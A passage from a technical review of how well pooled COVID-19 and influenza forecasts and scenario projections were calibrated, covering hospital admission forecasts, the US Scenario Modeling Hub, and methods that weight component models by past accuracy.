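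Two to four teams contributed at any time. Each submitted 2,000 simulated paths of the epidemic, and the consortium sampled equally from every team. In September 2020, the state of Victoria tied the easing of its restrictions to thresholds for the 14-day average case count. Because the consortium had whole paths, it could calculate the share that would meet each threshold by a given date, which the quantile format would not have allowed.

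The Australian teams reviewed one another's forecasts online and agreed each week which models to include, so they could screen out the extreme forecasts that distort a linear pool's tails. They most often excluded a model because its recent forecasts had been badly biased. A large open hub's organizers could hardly do the same with dozens of models whose workings they don't know.

| Period | Pooled forecasts | Coverage |
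|---|---|---|
| Before Delta | 302 | 50% intervals contained almost exactly 50% of outcomes |
| Delta | 183 | 50% intervals contained almost exactly 50% of outcomes |
| Omicron BA.1 | 94 | Below nominal |
| Omicron BA.2 and BA.5 | 208 | Slightly above nominal |
| Several variants | 89 | Slightly above nominal |

Australia kept local transmission very low until late 2021, and nearly half of the days in the evaluation had no cases. Zeros are easy to cover, so coverage on days with cases may have been lower than the early results suggest.

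The BA.1 wave was the first in which the virus spread widely across most of the country, and the one in which the intervals failed. The forecasts were too low during the surge and too high during the decline, and they put the peaks about two weeks late. The models overestimated how well vaccines would protect against Omicron, and they missed rapid changes in testing and the effect of the summer school holidays. Only 94 of the 876 pooled forecasts date from this period, so an average over all of them would largely hide the failure.

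Coverage recovered in later waves, although the central estimates were still wrong at the peaks. From March to May 2022, the forecasts tended to predict much higher peaks than occurred, but the observed peaks still fell inside the intervals, some of which were very wide. The one for Victoria on March 15 was so wide because of a single model, which the consortium kept because it was uncertain but consistent with the data. That model would have had little effect on a median ensemble, which would probably have given Victoria a narrower interval around a similar overestimate.

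The Australian teams also provided a rare example of forecasting a rise before reported cases began to increase. In mid-June 2022, they used new genetic data from New South Wales to estimate how much faster the BA.5 variant spread than its predecessors. Once they included this estimate, their forecasts switched from a decline to an increase in every state and territory while reported cases were still falling. Cases began to rise later that month. This is one episode, but it fits the view that many forecasts failed at the start of waves because information was missing.

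### Hospital admissions

The average delay between first symptoms and hospital admission in the United Kingdom was 4.6 days in one estimate, so recent cases help predict admissions next week but are little help for the week after. To forecast further ahead, a model that uses cases has to forecast the cases first.

*Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* measures how much errors in case forecasts worsen forecasts of admissions. The researchers forecast daily admissions for about 129 hospital trusts in England, each a group of one to three hospitals, on 30 dates between October 2020 and April 2021. They then repeated the forecasts using the cases that occurred instead of the case forecasts. For the model that depended most on cases, the relative WIS two weeks ahead improved from 1.09, worse than the baseline, to 0.67. Much of that model's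 error therefore came from the case forecasts.

Two weeks ahead, the 90% intervals from the average of the study's three models contained 76% of outcomes. Their width, on a sharpness measure that combines the 50% and 90% intervals, was 1.57, compared with 2.85 for the baseline. The pooled forecast had a clearly better WIS than the baseline, so the narrower intervals were worth having on average, but a trust that relied on the upper end of those intervals would have run short more often than it expected.

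The component models were part of the problem. The sharpest of the three, with a width of 0.97, had the worst coverage. It treated the median case forecast as certain, so its intervals left out all uncertainty about future cases. Two of the three models also used the same case forecasts beyond the first week, so they would have missed together when those forecasts were wrong.

England's national projections, which used a linear pool of more varied models, came closer to nominal coverage. Manley and colleagues describe how government and university groups produced them. Each group submitted quantiles from 5% to 95%, and the organisers fitted a skewed bell curve to each set and averaged the curves with equal weights. They published a combined projection only if at least three models were available. The widest interval was therefore 90%, which was too narrow for planning for a one-in-forty event.

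The evaluation covers November 2021 to December 2022, when several Omicron variants caused four waves of admissions.

| Target | 50% intervals | 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | Closest to nominal about 7 days ahead | Closest to nominal about 7 days ahead |
| Beds occupied | Better than any single model beyond 7 days | Too many outcomes inside up to about 12 days ahead |
| Deaths | Too many outcomes inside | Too many outcomes inside |

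The pooled projection had the best coverage overall. For admissions, one component had marginally better coverage at the 90% level, but only for the first three days. The pooled projection's intervals were among the widest, as expected from a linear pool, and for deaths they were wider than necessary.

All the models predicted too many admissions more often than too few, especially around the peaks. The combined projection's worst scores for admissions came on January 5, 2022, just after the first Omicron wave had peaked at an average of about 2,040 admissions a day. The outlook was so uncertain that month that the organisers published admissions projections only two weeks ahead, and on January 5 they published no combined projections for beds or deaths. The record at longer horizons therefore leaves out some of the hardest weeks, which probably makes coverage look better than it would if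 they were included.

For these projections, the government asked the modellers to assume that nothing would change except the population's immunity, so that ministers could see where current policy was leading. The projections were therefore not meant as forecasts. If the government or the public had reacted to an alarming projection, it would have missed even if it was right under its own assumptions. Manley and colleagues argue that this matters little because England had almost no legal restrictions in the period. But the last restrictions ended on February 24, 2022, about a quarter of the way through the period, and people can change their behaviour without a law.

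England's more recent operational forecasts also did well in a quieter period. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* covers pooled forecasts of hospital admissions made two weeks ahead. The 90% intervals often contained close to 90% of outcomes, and the COVID-19 intervals were best calibrated after the Christmas break. The influenza intervals were usually too wide, except at the start of the wave in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected and coverage dropped.

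The main evaluations of the US hub's pooled forecasts cover deaths and cases, although teams had submitted admissions forecasts since December 2020. Gerding and colleagues scored the pooled admissions forecasts with the WIS and the allocation score, neither of which measures how often the intervals contained the outcome.

In the California and Massachusetts study by Reich and colleagues, the 95% intervals of the selected single models contained between 89% and just under 95% of outcomes from June 2021 to the end of May 2022. The researchers fitted these models to the final, corrected data, an advantage that real-time forecasters don't have.

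On January 3, 2022, at the worst moment for these models, three of them forecast admissions in Massachusetts for January 31. The lower ends of their 80% intervals were 258, 268 and 1,032, and hospitals there admitted 198 patients. A pooled 80% interval would also have missed, because every pooling rule described earlier gives an interval that starts at 258 or higher.

Other countries also pooled forecasts of hospital demand, but their results are less informative about calibration. In France, a team at the Institut Pasteur averaged several of its own statistical models, which used early signals such as mobility data and the share of positive tests. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, this pooled forecast was on average more accurate than any of its components, but that result doesn't measure coverage.

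*An ensemble approach to short-term forecast of COVID-19 intensive care occupancy* (2020) reports pooled one-day-ahead forecasts for Italy's 20 regions in the first wave, with 99% intervals. Almost every outcome fell inside the interval, and a region's occupancy exceeded the upper limit only once. For Lombardy, the worst-hit region, the width of the interval was typically 20% of the forecast number of patients. Most people in intensive care one day are still there the next, so this is a much easier task than forecasting admissions two weeks ahead.

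### The evaluations side by side

The table below is most reliable for comparing cases with deaths in the same hub, or horizons for the same target. Comparisons between countries are much less reliable. The European evaluators removed weeks with heavily revised data. The German and Polish figures come from about 20 weeks, and the ones for human forecasts four weeks ahead cover slightly different weeks from the hub's. The Australian rows are for daily counts, which are noisier than weekly ones, and the English national rows are for projections that assumed no change in policy.

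The nominal levels also differ. If errors are normally distributed, 90% intervals that contain 76% of outcomes correspond to 95% intervals that contain about 84%. By that rough conversion, the English trusts' forecasts did a little better than the German and Polish case forecasts at the same horizon, though the English forecasts were for single hospital groups rather than whole countries.

| Place | Target and horizon | Pooling rule | Nominal level | Empirical coverage |
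|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | Deaths, 1–4 weeks | Quantile averaging, then median | 95% | 90% |
| US states | Cases, 1 week | Median | 95% | 89–92% |
| US states | Cases, 4 weeks | Median | 95% | Below 80% |
| 32 European countries | Deaths, 1–4 weeks | Quantile averaging, then median | 95% | About 95% |
| 32 European countries | Cases, 1 week | Quantile averaging, then median | 95% | About 95% |
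| 32 European countries | Cases, 2–4 weeks | Quantile averaging, then median | 95% | Below 95% and falling with horizon |
| Germany and Poland | Deaths, 2 weeks | Median | 95% | 95% |
| Germany and Poland | Cases, 2 weeks | Median | 95% | 79% |
| Germany and Poland | Cases, 4 weeks | Median | 95% | 61% |
| Germany and Poland | Cases, 2 weeks, human forecasters | Quantile averaging | 95% | 52% |
| Germany and Poland | Cases, 4 weeks, human forecasters | Quantile averaging | 90% | 38% |
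| Australia | Daily cases to the end of the Delta wave, 1–28 days | Linear pool | 50% | About 50% |
| Australia | Daily cases in the BA.1 wave, 1–28 days | Linear pool | 50% | Below 50% |
| English hospital trusts | Daily admissions, 14 days | Quantile averaging | 90% | 76% |
| England | Daily admissions, 1–21 days | Linear pool | 90% | Closest to 90% at about 7 days |
| England | Daily deaths, 1–21 days | Linear pool | 90% | Above 90% |

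## Were pooled long-range scenario projections calibrated?

Pooled long-range projections were overconfident, but far less so than their component models. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored 14 rounds of projections made three months to a year ahead. The pooled 95% intervals contained 79% of outcomes for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, while a typical single model's intervals contained 40% to 42%. These rates cover only the weeks in which the hub's assumptions about vaccines and variants were roughly right. They therefore depend on how the evaluators chose those weeks, and many of the evaluators had run the hub or supplied its models.

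### Two ways to miss

A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario projection estimates what would happen if certain conditions held. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) note in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that a projection gives probabilities for outcomes under its conditions, but usually not for the conditions themselves. Some scenarios aren't meant to come true. Planners needed a scenario without vaccination for comparison, so the hub's first round included one even though regulators had already approved a vaccine.

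A projection can therefore miss because its assumptions were wrong or because the model was badly calibrated. Let $P(x)$ be the number a model projects under assumptions $x$, let $Y(x)$ be the number that would have occurred under those assumptions, and let $x^*$ be the conditions that came about. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the visible error into two parts:

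$$P(x)-Y(x^*)=\underbrace{P(x)-Y(x)}_{\text{model error}}+\underbrace{Y(x)-Y(x^*)}_{\text{error from the assumptions}}.$$

Nobody can observe $Y(x)$ unless the assumptions come true, so the two parts are hard to separate. They can also cancel. Suppose a team assumes that 80% of adults get vaccinated and projects 60,000 hospital admissions. Only 70% get vaccinated, and there are 60,000 admissions, so the projection looks perfect. But if 80% had been vaccinated, there would have been 45,000 admissions. The model was 15,000 too high, and the wrong vaccination assumption hid that error.

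### Which weeks the evaluators scored

In most rounds, the hub's organisers and public health agencies picked two uncertain factors and set two levels for each, which made four scenarios. In Round 11, in December 2021, the factors were how easily the Omicron variant spread and how severe it was. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario, for the nation and the states, in the same 23 quantiles as the forecast hub's death forecasts. Most of the models were compartmental. The hub ran 16 rounds up to November 2022 but published only 14, because one was for practice and Omicron made another obsolete before its release.

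Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the two levels assumed for each factor bracketed the true value, as intended. Data existed to check 19 of the 28 factors, and 14 of those 19 did. Vaccine uptake was harder to guess. In Round 4, actual uptake fell within the assumed range in only three of 26 weeks.

In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant before the projections ended, on average 22 weeks into the projection period. The evaluators excluded every week after such a variant had passed 50% of infections nationally, which removed 79 of the 400 projection weeks. They excluded another 29 because Johns Hopkins University stopped updating the case and death counts used for scoring in March 2023, leaving 292 weeks.

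For each remaining week, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the best later estimates of vaccination and variant properties. In 173 of the weeks, two scenarios were equally plausible, so they kept both with equal weight. This left 31% of the scenario-week combinations that could have been scored.

The evaluators could not check some assumptions because they found no usable data on how far people had complied with restrictions, which mattered in Rounds 1 to 4, or on how well hypothetical later variants escaped immunity, which mattered in Rounds 13 to 16. They treated all levels of these factors as realistic. Rounds 13 to 16 supply nearly half of the 292 weeks, so much of the record comes from scenarios whose realism nobody could check.

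### Coverage and the pooling rule

The last two columns of the table give the pooled projection's WIS divided by that of a comparison forecast, so a value below 1 means the projection scored better. The first comparison is a baseline that assumes no change for the whole period. The second is the forecast hub's pooled forecast made four weeks before each date.

| Weekly outcome | Coverage of pooled 95% intervals | Coverage of single models (median and middle half) | WIS against baseline | WIS against four-week forecast |
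|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% (31–49%) | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% (31–54%) | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% (31–49%) | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The pooled intervals missed about four times as often as they should have, so Howerton and colleagues' description of their coverage as "near target levels" is generous. If errors were normally distributed, the pooled projections' errors were about 56% larger than their intervals implied, and a typical single model's errors were more than three times as large as its intervals implied.

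The projections' coverage was almost the same for all three outcomes, whereas coverage for forecasts one to four weeks ahead was clearly better for deaths than for cases. We would expect this from the lead-time explanation, because recorded cases are of very little help in predicting deaths six months ahead.

The baseline is easy to beat over such long periods, but the pooled projection still did worse in some rounds. In the worst round for cases, the pooled projection's WIS was 3.33 times the baseline's. The four-week forecast is much harder to beat because it usually had months of newer data, but a planner who needed a projection in March for the following August could not have used it.

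From Round 4, the hub's main pooled projection was a linear pool that left out the highest and lowest probabilities (exterior trimming). The organisers chose a linear pool because they thought the models represented different hypotheses about the epidemic. Howerton and colleagues had recommended linear pooling for that situation in a simulation study of pooling rules. Across the 42 combinations of round and outcome, the trimmed pool had the best WIS in 19 and was among the best three in 39. No single model came first as often.

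It also beat an untrimmed linear pool and the median of the models' quantiles, the rule the forecast hubs used. With so few models, the three rules treat a minority projection very differently. If one of six models projects a far larger wave than the rest, it supplies a sixth of the untrimmed pool's probability, enough to determine the upper end of the 95% interval, while trimming removes it. If two of the six project the large wave, the trimmed pool keeps one of them and its interval still extends to that wave, but the median excludes both.

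The trimmed pool had a better WIS than the untrimmed one, but probably not better coverage. Exterior trimming narrows intervals, and the trimmed intervals were too narrow. The untrimmed pool's 95% intervals very likely contained more outcomes, but the WIS penalty for their extra width outweighed the gain in coverage. A hospital planning for the 97.5% quantile might have preferred the untrimmed intervals.

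### Right assumptions, wrong projections

The worst rounds were 6 and 7, which covered the Delta wave in the second half of 2021. The scenarios in both rounds bracketed Delta's transmissibility, and those in Round 6 also bracketed vaccination, yet the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. The scenarios did not vary these factors, so most of the error came from the models. The projections did show that a resurgence was likely. Round 9, made when more was known about Delta, did better.

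The Omicron projections of Rounds 11 and 12 were the best. They followed the weekly course of the epidemic closely for three months and beat the four-week forecast for cases and admissions. The scenarios drew on early data from South Africa. Howerton and colleagues also think the wave was unusually predictable because the variant escaped existing immunity so well and behaviour changed little, but they say the reason for the success isn't completely clear.

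Round 13 projected a year ahead and did badly on every measure, although its assumption about waning immunity agreed with later research. All the teams were given the same average duration of protection and the same minimum level, but some models were very sensitive to exactly how immunity declined to that minimum. Cases were also low when the teams fitted their models, so the data gave them little information. In Rounds 14 to 16, the pooled projections included further waves of roughly the right size but were less accurate about their timing.

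Timing errors also affected the direction of the projections. In weeks when counts were rising, the pooled median showed a rise only 24% of the time and a fall 23% of the time. The false falls were about as common as the correct rises, although Howerton and colleagues call them relatively rare. The pooling rule is partly responsible, because a linear pool has a flat median when its models put the same wave in different months. The 95% quantile showed 46% of the rises but gave more false alarms in flat periods.

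### Did choosing the weeks afterwards flatter the coverage?

To assess how well the models were calibrated, Howerton and colleagues kept only the scenarios closest to reality. This was the simplest way to avoid counting wrong scenario assumptions as model errors. They chose these scenarios by comparing the scenarios' assumptions with data on vaccines and variants, without looking at which projections had come closest to the outcomes.

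For each round and outcome, the evaluators compared the scenario-weeks they had selected as realistic with the scenarios they had rejected and with the full projections, including the weeks after an unforeseen variant. The selected scenario-weeks scored best in 24 of 42 cases (57%). A supposedly less realistic set did better in the other 43%, which would be unlikely if the evaluators had in effect selected for good scores. But this result also weakens the case for the method. The pool was sometimes accurate even though its scenario assumptions were wrong, as in the vaccination example, and how closely events matched those assumptions was a poor guide to which errors came from the models themselves.

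Dropping the weeks after a new variant arrived probably does make coverage look better. Round 4 projected 26 weeks from the spring of 2021, but the evaluation keeps only the first 13, before Delta took over. A health department using the projections that spring could not have known which weeks would be evaluated. The 79% is an estimate of coverage when no unforeseen variant arrives, and one arrived in half of the rounds. The discarded weeks were also the furthest ahead, which are harder to project in any case. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that the selection could "tip the scales" against the forecasts, because forecasters could not submit several scenarios and be judged on the best.

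Some of the bias instead makes the models look worse. The evaluators used national vaccination figures to judge whether scenarios were plausible, but each team chose its own assumptions about how uptake would vary between states. Where a state's actual uptake was far from a team's assumption, the resulting error counts against the model even if the model was sound.

Howerton and Lessler, who both worked on the evaluation, later tested its method of scoring only the scenario nearer to actual conditions, and advised against it in most circumstances. They simulated epidemics in 50 places and had ten imperfect models project the final number of infections if 30% or 50% of people were vaccinated. The true vaccination rate fell somewhere in between. Because the simulation could also produce the outcomes at exactly 30% and 50%, they knew each model's real error. The method gave biased estimates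 of that error, hiding real errors in some places and making nearly perfect projections look bad in others.

Two other methods did better. One reran each model with the true vaccination rate and used the resulting errors to estimate what the errors would have been at 30% and 50%. These estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the true errors in 14 of 20 tests. The other used differences between places to estimate how many infections there would have been at each rate, and it succeeded in 10 of 20 tests.

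Either method would have been difficult for the hub. To rerun a model fairly, a team has to ignore everything it has learned since. The second method needs vaccination assumptions that can be compared state by state, but the hub had set them only for the nation. The simulation also used single-number projections and models whose structure was close to the truth. It gives good reason to doubt that the 79% is exact, but it can't show whether the figure is too high or too low.

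Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble2*, avoided choosing a scenario by combining all four into one projection, taking the median at each quantile level. For ten rounds from Round 5 onwards, they compared this projection with what happened and found it well calibrated overall. It also did better than any single model's scenarios combined in the same way.

This is good evidence that the hub's scenarios together gave a reasonable picture of the range of outcomes. It is weaker evidence about the calibration of each projection under its own assumptions, because a combination of scenarios can cover the outcome even when none of the four was well calibrated. Combining the scenarios also produces something close to a forecast, but Runge and colleagues argue that such a combination is a proper forecast only if the scenarios span all the important uncertainty and each has a stated probability.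 The hub never assigned probabilities, since most of its rounds served other purposes, such as comparing vaccination policies.

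## Did weighting models by past accuracy improve calibration?

Weighting improved calibration a little in some settings and not at all in others. The most complete evidence comes from the US hub, whose staff compared weighted and unweighted pools from July 2020 to March 2022. The weighted pools scored better for deaths throughout that period. For cases, they performed well until the spring of 2021 and then performed badly in the Delta and Omicron waves.

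A trained ensemble selects or weights its component models by past performance, while an untrained one treats them all alike. An untrained median gives intervals about as wide as a typical component's, and most of the components were overconfident. Giving the better models more influence ought to help, but the weights have to be estimated from a short, noisy record, and errors in them can outweigh the gains. Ray and colleagues note that in earlier work on seasonal diseases, equal weights often did about as well as trained ones, even with years of data to learn from.

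An accurate model can also be poorly calibrated. Weights based on WIS can therefore favour an overconfident model, such as the University of Southern California's death model, which scored well despite its poor coverage.

### From scores to weights

Each Monday, the trained method of Ray and colleagues went through five steps:

1. Calculate each model's relative WIS, $r_m$, over the last 12 weeks, using only forecasts whose outcomes were already known.
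2. Keep the ten models with the lowest $r_m$.
3. Give each of them the weight
$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\lambda r_m}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\lambda r_j}}.$$
4. Choose $\lambda$ by trying a range of values and keeping the one that would have given the pooled forecast the lowest WIS over the same 12 weeks.
5. At each quantile level, take the weighted median, which is the lowest value at which the models forecasting that value or less hold at least half of the total weight.

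If $\lambda$ is zero, all ten models have the same weight. As $\lambda$ increases, the best-scoring models get more of the weight. The example below uses five invented models and their 97.5% quantiles for one state's deaths.

| Model | Relative WIS | 97.5% quantile | Weight, $\lambda=0$ | Weight, $\lambda=5$ | Weight, $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 300 | 20% | 43% | 86% |
| B | 0.7 | 220 | 20% | 26% | 12% |
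| C | 0.8 | 200 | 20% | 16% | 2% |
| D | 0.9 | 210 | 20% | 10% | under 1% |
| E | 1.0 | 190 | 20% | 6% | under 1% |
| **Weighted median** | | | **210** | **220** | **300** |

At $\lambda=20$, model A has more than half of the weight, so the pooled forecast simply is model A's forecast. The median's protection against a single bad forecast is gone. (The hub's software interpolates between neighbouring values, which smooths these jumps.)

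The method estimates only one number a week, which limits the harm from a short record. Ray and colleagues also tried estimating every weight directly, by minimising the pooled forecast's past WIS. The best versions scored about as well, but their results depended more on the length of the training window and the number of models included. Using separate weights for each horizon slightly improved forecasts one and two weeks ahead but slightly worsened those three and four weeks ahead, for which fewer outcomes are known in time for training.

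Weighting models separately at each quantile level made the pooled distributions narrower and their tails less well calibrated, especially for cases, even though separate weights allow for the model with the best median not having the best tails. The likely reason is that 12 quiet weeks contain few outcomes in the tails. As long as no outcome exceeds any model's 97.5% quantile, the pinball loss at that level is lowest for the model with the lowest quantile. Training on a quiet period therefore favors the narrowest tails just before a wave.

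### The test

Ray's team developed these methods from late July 2020 to the end of April 2021. On May 3, 2021, they fixed the settings and chose four pools: the untrained mean and median of all models, and the weighted mean and median of the ten best. They then scored the four on state forecasts up to March 14, 2022, training each week on the data available that week. This second period would show whether a method had only fitted the quirks of the first nine months.

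In the development phase, the trained pools had a lower average WIS than the untrained pools for both cases and deaths, and their one-sided coverage was closer to nominal.

In the prospective test, training still improved the scores for deaths but made them worse for cases. The weighted median's average WIS for cases was about 2,400 higher than the untrained median's, and the weighted mean's was about 2,000 higher. Calibration improved unevenly. Outcomes fell at or below the weighted median's quantiles more often than the untrained median's, which improved calibration in the upper tail and slightly worsened it in the lower tail. The weighted mean was slightly better calibrated than the plain mean for deaths, but for cases it was better at only some quantile levels.

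This pattern looks more like an upward shift in the forecasts than a widening. The weighted median's 95% intervals were still about average in width compared with the component models' intervals, as the untrained median's were. Shifting the quantiles up helps case forecasts that are usually too low, but it doesn't help death forecasts that are well centred but too narrow.

The weighted median was better calibrated in the upper tail for cases but scored much worse, possibly because of a few very large overshoots near the peaks. Such misses would barely change a coverage rate but could easily dominate an average score. Reporting errors don't explain the ranking, which was the same after Ray's team removed the 531 combinations of place, date and horizon, out of 19,256, that data anomalies had affected.

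### Weight that came too late

Until June 2021, the trained case forecast relied heavily on LNQ-ens1. When its makers stopped submitting forecasts, the weight moved to Karlen-pypm, which predicted the start of the Delta wave but gained weight just as it began to overshoot the peak. The same thing happened with Johns Hopkins's Bucky model in the Omicron wave.

Weights based on past accuracy necessarily lag behind changes in model performance. A four-week forecast made on the first Monday of July can't be scored until August, and a good score then has to outweigh the rest of a 12-week record. By the time a model that had predicted the rise received a high weight, the wave was often near its peak.

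Ray and colleagues calculated the best possible weights after the outcomes were known. These gave the successful model a large weight at the start of each wave and removed that weight as the peak approached. The best weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so even knowing last week's exactly would have helped little in choosing this week's. Similarly, Moss and colleagues found that in Australia a model's ranking in recent weeks did not reliably predict its later ranking.

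The effect is clearest at the peaks. Ray's team identified 159 local peaks in the states' weekly cases and looked at forecasts made the week before each one. The trained pools were more accurate than the untrained median for the peak week, but their errors were much larger for the weeks after it because they predicted that cases would keep rising.

Training did not cause the same harm at the 146 local peaks in deaths, probably because the best death models often used reported cases to predict the decline. A few death models, including MechBayes and Karlen-pypm, were good month after month. The trained forecast of deaths did better than the untrained median in nearly every week, so the hub switched to it that November.

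The difference between cases and deaths depended on whether the models with the highest weights kept performing well, and Karlen-pypm did so for deaths but not for cases. Turnover among the ten selected models doesn't explain this, since 31 models were among the ten best for cases at some point over the whole period and 34 were for deaths.

### A limit on any one model's weight

In January 2022, Ray and colleagues tested a limit on the weight of any single model. They enforced it by ruling out every value of $\lambda$ that would give some model more than the limit. In the example above, a limit of 30% keeps $\lambda$ below about 2.3, so no model can decide the weighted median alone, and the pooled quantile is 220 even if past scores favour $\lambda=20$.

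All the trained forecasts up to January 3, 2022 were rebuilt with limits of 0.1 to 0.5 on each model's weight, and with no limit. With ten models, a limit of 0.1 means equal weights, which did poorly for both cases and deaths. For deaths, any limit of about 0.3 or more made little difference because the weights were seldom concentrated on one model. For cases, the limit greatly improved the average weighted interval score (WIS), and limits near 0.2 and 0.3 did best. Nearly all of that gain came in short periods around the peaks. The hub used a limit of 0.3 from January 2022.

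Lowering the limit made the 95% intervals contain the outcome slightly less often for both cases and deaths. One possible reason is that the models with the most weight tended to have better intervals than the rest of the ten, as LNQ-ens1 did for cases, so spreading the weight gave more influence to overconfident models. A hub choosing the limit by WIS would lose a little coverage but have much smaller errors at the peaks, which seems worthwhile. The limit of 0.3 was also chosen using the same waves that had revealed the problem, so it was not tested prospectively.

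### Europe

The same four pools were tested, with the same settings, on the European hub's forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. In Europe, the trained pools scored worse than the untrained median for deaths as well as cases.

Ray and colleagues suspect the cause was missing forecasts. Nearly every model in the US hub covered all 50 states, but about half of those in the European hub covered only a few countries. The method picked the ten best models overall, and in many countries only a few of the ten had submitted anything. It then scaled up the weights of those few to total 100%. If the only two available have weights of 25% and 5%, they become 83% and 17%, so the forecast for that country comes mostly from one model. The untrained median would have used every model that covered the country. Including all models, or estimating weights separately for groups of countries, might have helped.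 Ray's team didn't try either, because after tuning the method on the European data they could no longer have used those data as an independent test.

Sherratt and colleagues tried a different scheme on the European forecasts. They kept all the models and weighted each in inverse proportion to its relative WIS over its whole record. The table shows the resulting scores divided by the baseline's, so lower is better.

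| Target and horizon | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean | Unweighted median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Weighting improved the mean's scores for deaths one week ahead, probably by reducing the influence of models that had submitted extreme forecasts. Such forecasts already have little effect on the median, so weighting did not help there, and it made the median's scores worse four weeks ahead. The scores don't show whether coverage changed, though weighting had hardly altered it in Germany and Poland.

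### Influenza from 2022 to 2025

Past accuracy might be a better guide for influenza than for COVID-19, because influenza returns every winter. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied the COVID-19 hub's weighting formula, with its 0.3 limit, to forecasts of US influenza hospital admissions over three seasons. They trained the weights on the previous two, four or six weeks and pooled the forecasts by weighted mean or weighted median. They compared the six resulting versions with the untrained median that the CDC had used at the time, which is the baseline for relative WIS in this table.

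| Level and season | 50% intervals, untrained | 50% intervals, six trained | 95% intervals, untrained | 95% intervals, six trained | Relative WIS, six trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, 2022–23 | 46.3% | 45.4–51.2% | 81.2% | 81.5–88.4% | 0.87–0.95 |
| States, 2023–24 | 50.7% | 50.8–53.9% | 92.1% | 94.2–95.8% | 0.94–1.03 |
| States, 2024–25 | 61.3% | 57.4–61.1% | 91.4% | 93.4–94.9% | 0.96–1.04 |
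| Nation, 2022–23 | 57.7% | 40.4–61.5% | 80.8% | 71.2–78.8% | 0.97–3.59 |
| Nation, 2023–24 | 44.2% | 34.9–46.5% | 90.7% | 89.5–94.2% | 0.91–1.11 |
| Nation, 2024–25 | 70.2% | 63.1–76.2% | 91.7% | 91.7–96.4% | 0.80–1.08 |

The state results are the best evidence that training can improve calibration. In all three seasons, every trained version's 95% intervals had coverage closer to 95% than the untrained median's did, usually by two to seven percentage points, but only 13 of the 18 also had a better WIS. The 50% intervals changed little.

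Some of that gain may not come from the accuracy weights. The trained pools included only models whose teams had submitted forecasts in every week of the training period, which left four to nine models for the states in 2022–23. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of weighting from the effect of dropping irregular contributors. Comparing the trained pools with equally weighted pools of the same models would have separated the two effects.

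The national results are much noisier. In 2022–23 they come from about 50 forecasts, so the gap between 80.8% and 78.8% coverage amounts to a single outcome. In that season the trained medians' WIS stayed within 10% of the untrained median's, but the trained means' WIS was two to three and a half times as high, which is the kind of failure an extreme component forecast causes.

No version consistently performed best. The median trained on six weeks of forecasts beat the untrained median in the first two seasons, both nationally and for the states, but did worse at both levels in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed fast. Versions trained on two weeks did best that year. Nobody could have known in advance which window to use, so picking the best of six versions for a table after the season overstates the benefit of training. A six-week version also can't start until there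 are six weeks of forecasts, and because the teams and models change every year, there are no weights for the first weeks of a season. Frutos and colleagues think the untrained median may remain the better choice until one trained version proves consistent.

More past data wouldn't necessarily solve this. Wattanachit and colleagues learned their weights from at least six earlier flu seasons, and their linear pool still did worse than the versions they had corrected for miscalibration.

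### Weights that change with the epidemic

Ray and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to let the weights depend on the state of the epidemic, so that a model good at predicting rises would get more weight during rises and less near peaks. This is difficult because a model must have forecast several waves before anyone can tell what it is good at.

In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) simulated 324 outbreaks with different severities and patterns of social contact. They ran 14 models on every outbreak and sorted the forecast dates into five groups by the current reproduction number, from below 0.5 to 3 and above. The best models differed between groups, so the researchers' adaptive pool estimates the reproduction number on the forecast date, takes the five models with the best average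 rank in that group and weights them by the inverse of the rank.

The adaptive pool scored best on the simulated outbreaks, with the plain median close behind. On real hospital data from the COVID-19 pandemic, the plain median scored best. The simulated and real epidemics may have favoured different models, and the real reproduction number has to be estimated from noisy counts. Béchade and colleagues compared scores but not coverage, so the effect of such weights on calibration is still unknown.

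Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) report coverage in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*. They weighted models with rules from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between slot machines that have paid well and others that might pay better. One rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a model at random with probability $\varepsilon$ on each past day and otherwise picks the model with the smallest error so far. Each model's weight is its share of the picks. Another rule, EXP3, adjusts the weights continuously. They applied the rules to ten simple models of daily US cases in three waves of 2020 and 2021, and pooled the results either by averaging the models' simulated paths or by drawing each day's value from one model chosen at random according to the weights.

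| Weights | How the models were combined | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean width (cases a day) | Mean WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Averaged | 76.3% | 115,519 | 25,381 |
| Inverse of past WIS | Averaged | 75.8% | 117,441 | 24,915 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Averaged | 75.4% | 106,816 | 25,477 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Drawn at random | 89.8% | 184,368 | 24,898 |
| EXP3 | Averaged | 81.8% | 131,529 | 24,773 |
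| EXP3 | Drawn at random | 90.8% | 203,882 | 24,439 |

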